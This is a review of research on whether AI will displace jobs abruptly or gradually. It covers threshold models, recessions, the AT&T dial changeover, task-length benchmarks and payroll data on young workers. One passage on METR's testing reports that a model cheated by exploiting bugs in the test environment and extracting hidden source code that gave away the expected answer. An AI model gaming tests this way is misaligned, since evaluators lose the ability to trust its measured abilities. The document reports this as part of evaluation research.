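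Her total working time falls without a jump, from 200 minutes at p = 0.5 to about 83 at p = 0.75, because it is best to switch exactly where the old and new arrangements take equally long. Chaining alone would therefore produce a jump in how people use AI and a series of kinks in the demand for labor. For employment to jump, firms would also have to redraw the jobs. The paper does not predict how they would do so, because AI makes it cheaper both to fill broad jobs and to split work among people.

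*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a similar pattern that arises from learning on the job. Automating the first few tasks in a linked group changes output little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the tasks AI cannot do. Automating the rest has a larger effect.

The evidence so far supports the early stages of this mechanism. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* combines Claude conversations with the order of tasks in business processes and occupations. AI does neighboring steps together far more often than would happen by chance, and people are more likely to give it a particular step in workflows where it also does the steps on either side. People hand over fewer of the steps that suit AI when those steps are scattered through a workflow. A language model supplied the order of tasks for occupations, but the same pattern held in processes that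 practitioners had put in order themselves. Because the study compares workflows at one point in time, it shows that steps depend on each other but not whether firms will reorganize abruptly when AI gets better.

Radiologists seem to be at the stage where AI helps them. Imas's essay reports more than 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and describes them as assisting radiologists rather than replacing them. The theory predicts this stage before AI automates the last task in a job, so the radiology example is weak evidence about what happens afterwards. None of these works documents an occupation that AI first made more valuable and then eliminated.

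The first change in the data should be a rise, possibly in jumps, in the share of a job's tasks that people hand over to AI. Pay and output per worker would rise at the same time, whereas competition from all-AI firms would push pay down before the jobs disappeared. So economists could not take rising pay in an exposed occupation as a sign that its jobs were safe. They would also have to know how many tasks still need a person and how close AI is to doing them.

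### Firms that wait for a downturn

Replacing workers with AI has a one-off cost in software, retraining and sales lost while staff learn the new system. A firm will put off the change until the yearly saving is large enough to justify this cost, and it may wait longer if it expects the technology to get cheaper. A downturn can lead many firms to switch at the same time, because they lose few sales to the disruption when staff are already idle.

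Suppose a firm spends $2 million on software and training to reorganize. It also loses $2 million in sales if it reorganizes in good times, but none in a slump. If the savings must cover these costs within three years, the firm needs to save $1.33 million a year to go ahead in good times, but only $0.67 million in a slump. Suppose also that AI progress adds $0.2 million a year to each firm's potential saving. In a long boom, firms reach $1.33 million and reorganize at a steady rate. When a slump comes, every firm that could save between $0.67 million and $1.33 million reorganizes, so more than three years' worth of reorganizations happen during the slump. After sales recover, few firms have reason to reorganize for another three years.

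In this example, the slump changes when jobs are lost but not how many are eventually lost. It causes a large jump in losses if the one-off costs are high relative to the yearly saving and many firms have been waiting.

The best-known evidence concerns an earlier wave of technology. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, which first circulated in 2012, the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine occupations in the United States, such as clerk or machine operator, in which people follow set procedures that computers and machines can often take over. Roughly nine tenths of the job losses in these occupations since the mid-1980s occurred within a year of a recession. The jobs had come back after earlier recessions but largely did not after those of 1991, 2001 and 2009. Jaimovich and Siu argue that this explains why total employment recovered so slowly after those three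 recessions.

Steady automation could also produce net job losses that are concentrated in recessions. In a hypothetical ten-year cycle, automation removes 1% of the original jobs every year. Weak demand removes another 9% in the one slump year, and growing demand adds 1% back in each of the nine good years. Employment then falls by 10% in the slump and stays flat in the other years, even though firms automated at the same pace throughout. To show that recessions speed up automation, economists need evidence of what firms did during them.

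In *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*, Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan raised the related objection that middle-skill jobs had always been more sensitive to recessions than others, partly because many are in volatile industries. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested whether technology had slowed employment recoveries abroad in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, using recoveries from 71 recessions in 28 industries and 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. In recent decades, employment did not recover more slowly in industries with more routine work or in those more exposed to robots. If technology slowed employment recoveries in the United States, it did not do so in other rich countries.

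*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, by Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, provides more direct support by comparing American cities. In places that the 2007–09 recession hit harder, employers raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements, and the increase lasted at least until the end of 2015. The same places and firms also invested more in equipment. Comparing cities avoids the problem with national timing, since they all had access to the same technology. The study shows that employers changed whom they were looking for, but it doesn't measure how many jobs they eliminated.

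Recessions do not always speed up automation. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, was replacing switchboard operators with machines when the Great Depression began. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that the company's investment fell and the conversion slowed in the late 1930s. Firms lose less by disrupting their work in a downturn, but they also have less money to invest, and AT&T had to buy equipment for whole cities. Firms mostly rent AI as a service, so a shortage of cash may matter less to those adopting it, although firms that need to rebuild their own systems could face AT&T's problem on a smaller scale.

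Of the four mechanisms, this one would give the least warning. While firms wait, AI use may rise with little change in employment, just as it would if AI were never going to replace anyone. Once a recession starts, layoffs also rise for ordinary reasons. The earliest useful sign would be an unusually large share of permanent layoffs in exposed occupations during a recession. The US household survey separates these from temporary layoffs by whether people expect their employer to call them back. The next sign would be hiring that stayed low in those occupations after sales had recovered.

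### One-day changeovers

AT&T's operators connected local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. By the early 1890s, inventors had developed a working alternative, a dial on each telephone that drove switching machines at the exchange, but AT&T's engineers did not recommend it for large cities until 1917. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) give two reasons for the delay. The operators' work was tied to the rest of the business, which AT&T had to adapt first, and the machines were worth their cost only in larger markets.

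Each city switched to dial service abruptly, after long preparation. AT&T's local companies spent two or three years getting regulatory approval, installing equipment, distributing dial telephones and printing new directories. Workers then took a few minutes to cut the wires to the old switchboards and connect the machines.

Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date each city's changeover. They studied about 2,800 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because companies usually converted places of that size all at once. By 1940, 261 had changed over. The dates differed even between similar neighbors. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, switched in March 1939. The researchers compared census records from before and after each changeover with those of cities that had not switched, allowing for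 different trends in cities of different sizes.

Young, white, American-born women held most of the operator jobs. The number of them working as operators had been growing modestly before the changeover, then fell by 50% to 80% and did not recover. The census comes only every ten years, so the evidence that the drop was immediate comes from comparing cities that had switched shortly before a census with cities that had switched longer ago. Even so, the two-year estimates show the full fall at once, with no sign of further decline.

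The changeover removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by this group of women. It affected a larger share of them, because up to 40% of operators left each year and many women did the job briefly when they were young. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that it may have closed off an entry-level job to 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected generations.

Women who already worked as operators fared worse than those who came after them. The researchers linked census records with genealogists' family trees to follow about 27,000 operators for ten years each, and compared them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhoods. In cities that switched, operators were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators a decade later, about a third below the usual rate. Those over 25 were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Operators who kept working were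 more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

Later generations of young women were as likely to have a job as earlier ones. More of them became typists and secretaries, or took lower-paid work such as serving food. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for the available workers. Employment recovered less in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had weakened demand.

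Almost none of this was visible in the national figures. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, although many cities had already switched to dial by then. The total fell only in the 1930s, to 153,000 in 1940. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the conversion finished in 1978. The share of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 59% in 1930 to 28% in 1940, because the remaining long-distance and emergency calls required experienced staff, who tended to be older.

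Switching to a new technology cuts jobs suddenly when a service has to run entirely on one system or the other and one employer decides the date. Few jobs that AI might take over are like this. A law firm can try AI on one contract, whereas it was hard to convert only half of a telephone exchange to dialing. The closest parallel is probably a call center that moves all its incoming calls to an AI system in one weekend. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that local telephone operators lost their work more abruptly than most people whose jobs are at risk today, and that AI could affect a much larger share of employment than telephone switching did. A local economy that found new work for 2% of its young women might struggle to find it for a larger group.

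AT&T's local companies spread their changeovers over six decades. Employers that rent the same AI models could make their changeovers closer together in time, but each would still have to prepare separately.

That preparation would give warning of the layoffs, since supplier contracts, regulatory filings and spending on installation would come well before them. An employer that knew the date of the changeover could fill vacancies with temporary staff until then. With 40% annual turnover, most of the permanent workforce would be gone within two years. The first change in the labor statistics might therefore be a drop in permanent hiring, while the number of people at work stayed the same until the changeover.

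### What could smooth the change

Even when one of these mechanisms is present, several factors make sudden job cuts less likely. People leave jobs on their own, firms reach their thresholds at different times, and lower prices can bring in more customers. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, adds that employers can keep adjusting what each job contains. Smooth progress in AI then changes the content of jobs gradually, and reorganization becomes abrupt only when the number of separate jobs changes or when standard interfaces make work easier to divide. This can protect some workers more than others. For example, a rule that keeps a set of tasks together may save the senior job but eliminate the junior role that used to do the automated tasks.

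The price of AI could also rise as firms adopt it. Imas and colleagues assume that the price doesn't depend on demand, but they list limited capacity among the practical obstacles that their model leaves out. In the example of competing firms, human jobs vanish once AI output passes 20 per agent. If higher demand raised the cost of an agent from 1 to 1.1, human firms could survive until AI output reached 22. Some firms would switch, the price would rise, and the rest would wait for more capacity. Human jobs would then disappear about as fast as AI companies could add computing power.

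In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), the labor needed to build AI also slows the replacement of workers. AI competes with some workers, such as people who write routine code, but building it takes engineers and researchers whom other industries also want. AI begins to replace workers once its productivity passes a first threshold, and it replaces them completely in ordinary production at a second. Between the two, replacement is gradual because each expansion of AI draws scarce engineers away from other work and raises their pay. In this model, the displaced workers move into building AI at lower wages rather than becoming unemployed.

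The gap between the two thresholds depends on how much scarce labor AI production uses. Suppose the replaceable workers account for 30% of the value of ordinary production and the engineers for 10%. If engineers also account for half the cost of producing AI, its productivity has to rise about 2.2-fold between the first replacement and the last. If they account for a tenth, it has to rise only about 4%. If AI production needs no scarce labor, the thresholds coincide and replacement happens all at once. The gap would therefore shrink if AI took over more of the work of building AI.

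## AI's performance and use on individual work tasks

Small improvements in AI could lead to large job cuts, but a jump in its ability on work tasks could cause sudden cuts more directly, because employers could use it for work it could not do a year earlier. Researchers look for such jumps by giving many AI models the same tasks and comparing older models with newer ones. Job losses also depend on how much work people give to AI, which researchers measure separately with surveys and usage records.

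### A test on thousands of ordinary tasks

The broadest test is the July 2026 version of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens and colleagues at MIT. They used GPT-4 to select, from 18,786 tasks in the O\*NET list, the 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote practical cases of each task, each about 150 words long and containing everything needed for a written answer. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each case.

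The graders were in the United States, had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and did not know that AI had written the answers. They estimated how long the task would take a person and scored each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. A score of 1 means somebody would have to start again, and scores of 4 to 6 mean the answer helps but needs editing. At 7 the answer meets the minimum without edits, at 8 it matches an average worker's, and at 9 it is better. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

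Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. To see how success depends on the length of a task, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve:

chance of a usable answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)), where L = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T).

AI is less likely to give a usable answer, meaning one that scores 7 or more, on tasks that take a person longer. The estimated chance is 69% for a six-minute task, 63% for one hour, 57% for ten hours and 50% for a hundred hours. Each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.27, which is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points near the average success rate.

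### Why a flat curve means gradual gains

Suppose a new model does tasks of any length as well as the old model did tasks one-tenth as long. The improvement on a given task depends on the slope, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the old model succeeded half the time on a task, the new one succeeds 57% of the time with a slope of −0.27 and 95% of the time with an illustrative slope of −3.

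| Slope | Task a tenth as long | Task the old model did half the time | Task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 57% → 63% | 50% → 57% | 43% → 50% |
| −1.08 | 75% → 90% | 50% → 75% | 25% → 50% |
| −3 | 95% → 99.8% | 50% → 95% | 5% → 50% |

With the steepest curve, people who do tasks of one particular length get little warning before their work changes. With the flattest, AI affects everyone's work, but gradually.

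Mertens and colleagues found a broad gain across task lengths when they compared models from 2025 with those from 2023 and 2024. The curve of success rate against task length moved up and kept almost exactly the same slope. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models went from roughly 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to just above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. By contrast, models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer.

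In the same data, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is more than a twentyfold increase a year. This growth looks dramatic, but success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases the length of task that AI can complete 60% of the time. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure success on a given task, which rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

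### The steeper curve for software tasks

The slope of −1.08 in the table is their estimate from data collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and runs each AI model on the same tasks, usually six times each. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

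The time horizon for software tasks has doubled about every four months, compared with every 2.7 months for the office tasks above. But success falls more steeply with task length for software, so an eightfold longer time horizon after a year would raise success on a task from 50% to about 73%. Success on any given software task was rising faster than on an office task, even though the time horizon for office tasks was doubling faster.

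Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference in slope between their data and METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed its slope only to −0.99. Errors in graders' estimates of how long tasks take would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole gap. Subject matter does not explain it either, since the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in their data was only −0.29.

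They think the kind of task matters more, and they offer a model to explain why. In the model, a task fails at the first serious error in a chain of dependent steps. The curve is steep if longer tasks have much longer chains, and flat if they mostly contain more separate pieces. Finding a bug in a large program involves a chain of dependent steps, while a long staff handbook is mostly a set of separate sections, where a mistake in one need not spoil the others.

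Their test probably makes long tasks look easier than they are at work. Answers were limited to 700 words, and each case supplied all the facts in advance. A task that would take an employee three days therefore didn't require finding files or asking colleagues, and an early mistake couldn't ruin later days' work. The word limit may not have constrained the models much, since 84% of answers ran to fewer than 600 words. But a test of single written replies cannot show how often AI would fail over three days, so the flat slope is better evidence about memos, plans and analyses than about whole projects.

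The slope also varies by job family. It was clearly negative in about half of the 22 families and close to zero or too uncertain to tell in the others. The clearly negative slopes ranged from −0.14 for office support to −0.39 for personal care and service. Legal work had the lowest success rate, just under 50%, and a slope near zero, but with only 600 ratings, the true slope could be as steep as about −0.3. No family's slope was close to METR's −1.08.

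Even on METR's steeper curve, AI does not master all tasks of a given length at once. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third and always failed at another third. It could therefore have succeeded at one employee's tasks and failed at another's, even if both sets of tasks took people the same time.

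Some apparent leaps in the time horizon may also come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose at a nearly constant rate. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Steady improvement would have looked fast over the first range and slower over the second.

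METR's estimate of the overall trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were systematically fast or slow. Economists can therefore rely on the trend to judge whether progress has been smooth, but the date when AI became able to do a four-hour task could fall within a wide range.

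### The newest models have outgrown the test

METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often did what METR counts as cheating by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. They were too far apart to show whether the model's ability had jumped or continued along the existing trend.

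*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, presents newer measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress was still exponential on tasks that software can check automatically, but AI was weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

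AI's performance is similarly uneven in companies' records of real work. *Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, measures how the company's staff use AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce a model) but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. These tasks are all part of AI research at one company, so an average for the whole job would hide which parts AI can already do.

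The gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work widens when users need reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate the length of tasks AI can complete, then compares the estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For the best models available on September 1, the benchmarks implied that AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. The internal data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam derived the benchmark estimate from a different index, not from a METR measurement, and he notes that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. These problems could explain part of the more than hundredfold gap, but probably not all of it.

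A logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at three hours, has a slope of about −1.3, much closer to METR's than to the −0.27 for written tasks. This is a rough calculation, and the two figures may not describe the same model. It suggests that long assignments in software research are much harder for AI than short ones, and that this is not just a quirk of METR's tests.

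### A bend in early 2026

AI models may have started improving faster recently. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

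That is a kink, but it describes one company's models on one company's code over less than a year, and log-perplexity does not translate directly into success at work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can train models by rewarding correct results. It found no speed-up on a benchmark that gave models no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, too little to rule one out.

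The bend matters for interpreting the flat curve because the newest model in that study dates from August 2025. On the study's trend, the log-odds of success rise by about 0.36 a year, which would take a task from 70% success to 77% after one year. If the pace doubled, success would reach 83%. A flat curve means gains are spread across tasks of all lengths, but it doesn't limit how quickly they arrive.

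### When smooth gains cross an employer's standard

An employer may not care whether AI succeeds 70% or 77% of the time if the job requires 95%. Suppose a mistake costs a firm $1,000 and a worker's time on the task costs $100. If the firm uses AI without checking its work and the AI itself costs almost nothing, the expected cost of mistakes falls below the $100 cost of the worker's time once the success rate passes 90%. A gain from 89% to 91% then changes the firm's decision, even if the success rate had been rising gradually.

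If the trend above continues, AI's success rate on tasks of an hour and a half would reach 90% around 2029. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks in their data by 2030, but they consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Near-perfect success at the stricter standard of an average worker's quality would take until about 2035.

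How abruptly employers switch depends on how much their standards differ. The table compares the flat curve for written tasks with METR's steeper one, assuming both trends continue.

| | Written tasks (slope −0.27, doubling every 2.7 months) | Software tasks (slope −1.08, doubling every 4 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one task to go from 80% to 95% success | 4.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Delay before 10-hour tasks reach the success rate that 1-hour tasks have now | 9 months | 13 months |

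If some employers accept 80% and others require 95%, the flat curve spreads their decisions about a written task over more than four years. But if an insurer or regulator set one standard for everybody, one-hour and ten-hour tasks would meet it within nine months of each other because the curve is flat, so a worker could not gain much time by moving to longer assignments.

### How much work people hand to AI

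AI still accounts for a small part of working time. *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites surveys by Bick and colleagues in which employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. Respondents reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. In a 40-hour week, that is 1.6 to 2.5 hours of use and 34 to 53 minutes saved.

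Savings that small are hard to turn into job cuts. A firm of 50 people that saves 2.2% of everyone's time frees up the equivalent of one worker, but that time is spread across all 50 people, at less than an hour a week each. The firm could leave a vacancy unfilled, or its staff could do a little more work or finish a little earlier.

These averages can miss the changes that matter most for a threshold. The surveys ask employed people about their hours, so they omit software that runs unattended and anyone who has already lost a job to it. A call center that moved every call to an AI system would disappear from the data rather than raise the average. The averages also don't show how AI use is spread among workers. A figure of 6.3% could mean that everyone uses it for two and a half hours a week, or that one worker in sixteen uses it all day and the rest never do.

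AI use does not closely follow the exposure scores either. Across 22 broad occupation groups, Meng and Chen found that groups with higher exposure tended to spend more hours with AI, but the relationship was weak, and one of their two confidence intervals included zero. If economists compare high-exposure and low-exposure jobs with similar AI use, they will tend to find little difference in employment whether or not AI is displacing people.

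The share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's business survey grew from 3.7% in the fall of 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to Anthropic's September 2025 index report. This steady growth looks like the lower part of an S-curve, but it doesn't show where adoption will level off. Because the survey runs every two weeks, it could date a sudden rise well. However, its main question has a yes-or-no answer, so a law firm where one partner drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed all its document review to AI, and a firm that moves from light to heavy use does not change the total.

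The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use AI as well as whether they do. Its September 2025 report found that the share of Claude chat conversations in which users hand over a whole task had grown from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Continued growth might have been the rapid shift from assisting to automating that a threshold should produce, but by that November the balance on the chat service had moved back toward assisting. Businesses that build Claude into their own software provide better evidence, because the mix of people using the chat service keeps changing. In the September report, 77% of these businesses' use was automating, compared with about half on the chat service.

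Businesses choose this route when they already want to automate something, so the 77% does not show that firms in general are replacing workers. A change over time would be better evidence. Meng and Chen's observed exposure score counts automating use in full and assisting use at half. If people use AI as an assistant for 40% of an occupation's work, the score is 0.2, and it would double to 0.4 if they handed over the same tasks completely. A sharp rise in an occupation's score while the range of tasks covered stays the same would therefore be an early sign that AI had passed some level of quality or cost.

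### From faster tasks to more output

AI raises output on individual tasks more than it raises the output of finished products. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

The simplest explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time behind each release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but leaves design, review, testing and approval unchanged. The time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77% of its original length, so the team can release 30% more. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could release only 56% more. The 36% was chosen to fit the result, and other explanations would fit too. Programmers might use AI to write more code than a release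 needs, or start more projects that they never finish.

The gains in lines of code and in releases have different implications for jobs. The increase in lines of code might suggest that a firm needs only about a third as many programmers. The 30% increase in releases implies that a firm could cut its team by less than a quarter, if each release is worth as much as before. But customers did not download more, which gives firms less reason to keep all their programmers. The study measures output rather than staffing, so it does not show whether firms cut jobs.

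Reviewing and testing are bottlenecks in programming, so output per programmer could still rise steeply if AI took over those tasks too. A long period of disappointing productivity figures is therefore consistent with either a permanently modest effect or a large one that arrives late.

### Adoption patterns that would signal a threshold

A threshold effect should show up in how AI use differs between firms before it shows up in the average. For example, 100 insurance firms might hand an average of 20% of their claims work to AI. If displacement is gradual, most of them might hand over between 10% and 30%. If there is a threshold, 80 firms might hand over about 2% and the other 20 about 92%. Few firms would stay in between for long, because a firm that passed the threshold would move almost directly from low to high use.

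This kind of split would be strong evidence only among similar firms. Software companies and farms will differ greatly in their use of AI for reasons unrelated to any threshold, so researchers should compare firms of the same size in the same industry. They should also follow the same firms over time, because a single survey can't distinguish firms that have used AI for nearly everything since they were founded from firms that switched recently. Only the recent switches show existing employers crossing a threshold.

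The current Census question could not reveal such a split, because all 100 of these firms would answer yes. Asking firms what share of a particular task they give to AI would reveal it, as would measuring each firm's spending on AI relative to its payroll.

Heavy AI use can also coexist with plenty of human work. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, while the company says that people remain central to its research. A gap in AI use between firms would therefore point to displacement only if the heavy users also began hiring fewer people than similar firms that use AI lightly.

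## Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations

Young people are an obvious group to check for an effect of AI on hiring. Employers can cut the number of young workers just by leaving vacancies open, and they give beginners much of the routine reading, writing and analysis that language models do well. Unemployment among new US graduates also rose 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. That rate covers graduates in every field, so by itself it is weak evidence of AI's effect.

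The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a payroll study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in August 2025 and revised in November 2025 and August 2026.

### A shortfall of 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count full-time employees under 70 at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Keeping the set of firms fixed means that a firm's existing employees aren't counted as new hires when it becomes an ADP client. But the sample leaves out new firms and firms that closed, and its employment grew faster than the national total. The economists rank occupations by the 2023 exposure scores described earlier and divide them into fifths.

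Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. The researchers conclude that AI has not displaced workers across the economy.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. About 57% of the age group worked in the two most exposed fifths at the start, so out of every 1,000 young workers the change was roughly this:

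| Ages 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 |

If exposed employment had also grown by 10%, there would be 110 workers for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, which is 19% fewer (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). Accounts of the study cite both this 19% shortfall and the 21-percentage-point difference between the two growth rates.

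The shortfall would overstate the harm if some young people took less exposed jobs because they could not get exposed ones. If that were true of all 43 added workers in less exposed jobs, exposed employment would have been 550 without AI instead of 627, and the shortfall would be 8%. The number of such people is unknown, but they cannot account for the whole gap, because exposed employment fell by more than less exposed employment rose.

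Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total.

Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell in every region of the United States, by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. When states are grouped by Claude use relative to the size of their labor force, young workers' employment in these occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the group with the highest use. That is what one would expect if AI were responsible, although those states may differ from the rest in other ways that affect young people's jobs. Young women's employment fell more on average than young men's, which fits with more young women than young men working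 in the exposed occupations that are shrinking.

The study also finds that the gap has widened steadily, comes from reduced hiring, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as three of "six facts", along with the absence of general displacement, the 19% shortfall and hardly any divergence in base pay. They stress that the facts describe what happened and do not measure AI's effect.

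### Why earlier versions said 13% and 16%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the relative decline at 13% in their first version, which used data to July 2025, and at 16% in November, with data to September. These two figures measure something different from the 19% figure, so the three can't be read as a steady climb.

The 13% and 16% came from a regression that compares exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm, so it removes changes that affected the whole firm. Suppose rising interest rates lead a mortgage lender to cut every group of staff by 10%. A simple comparison of occupations would count the lender's lost clerks and analysts toward the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, but the regression would not, because the lender's less exposed staff shrank by the same percentage. However, the regression would also remove a real effect of AI if AI led a firm to hire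 fewer people of every kind.

The 19% shortfall comes from the ratio of 89 to 110, with no adjustment for firms. By the same measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

The economists say they prefer the ratio because it requires no modeling choices, but the regression results had also become less stable. For the 2026 revision, they improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing job titles. In the August 2025 version, one within-firm estimate put the relative decline at about 11% in the most exposed fifth and 10% in the next. With the same rules for choosing firms, the revised data give about 5% and 12%, and the 5% is not statistically significant. Looser rules give about 7% and 11%, both statistically significant.

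Within firms, the estimate for the most exposed fifth of jobs has roughly halved since the first version, while the estimate for the second most exposed fifth has changed little. Much of the gap between the most and least exposed jobs must therefore come from differences between firms, a conclusion the first version supported less strongly.

### How steadily the gap has widened

The shortfall reached 15% in the 32 months after ChatGPT's release, an average of 0.47 points a month. Over the next eleven months it grew by four points, an average of 0.36 points a month. Both numbers are rounded, so the pace may have been nearly constant, but it clearly did not speed up. AI models improved a great deal over those eleven months. If AI had suddenly become worth using in place of beginners for many employers, the shortfall should have grown faster.

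An abrupt cut in hiring can still produce a smooth decline in employment, as at the firm of 100 that cut its yearly hires from 30 to 20. The narrow age band allows a rough check for this. Someone who was 23 when ChatGPT came out had turned 26 and left the group by the end of 2025, so nearly everyone in the group in June 2026 had started a career after the release. If employers had cut hiring once, in November 2022, and then held it steady, most of the effect should have appeared by now.

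Suppose people join exposed occupations at an even rate between their 22nd and 26th birthdays and stay until they age out of the group. After a single cut in hiring, the share of the eventual shortfall that has appeared after t years is

share = t ÷ 2 − t² ÷ 16, for t up to 4.

After a single cut in hiring, 89% of the full effect would have appeared by July 2025 and 99% by June 2026. A shortfall of 15% in July 2025 would therefore have grown to just under 17% by June 2026, but it grew to 19%. Because people also quit, the effect of a single cut would have appeared even sooner, which makes the gap between the predicted and actual shortfalls larger. By this rough calculation, hiring in exposed occupations kept deteriorating relative to other occupations after any initial drop.

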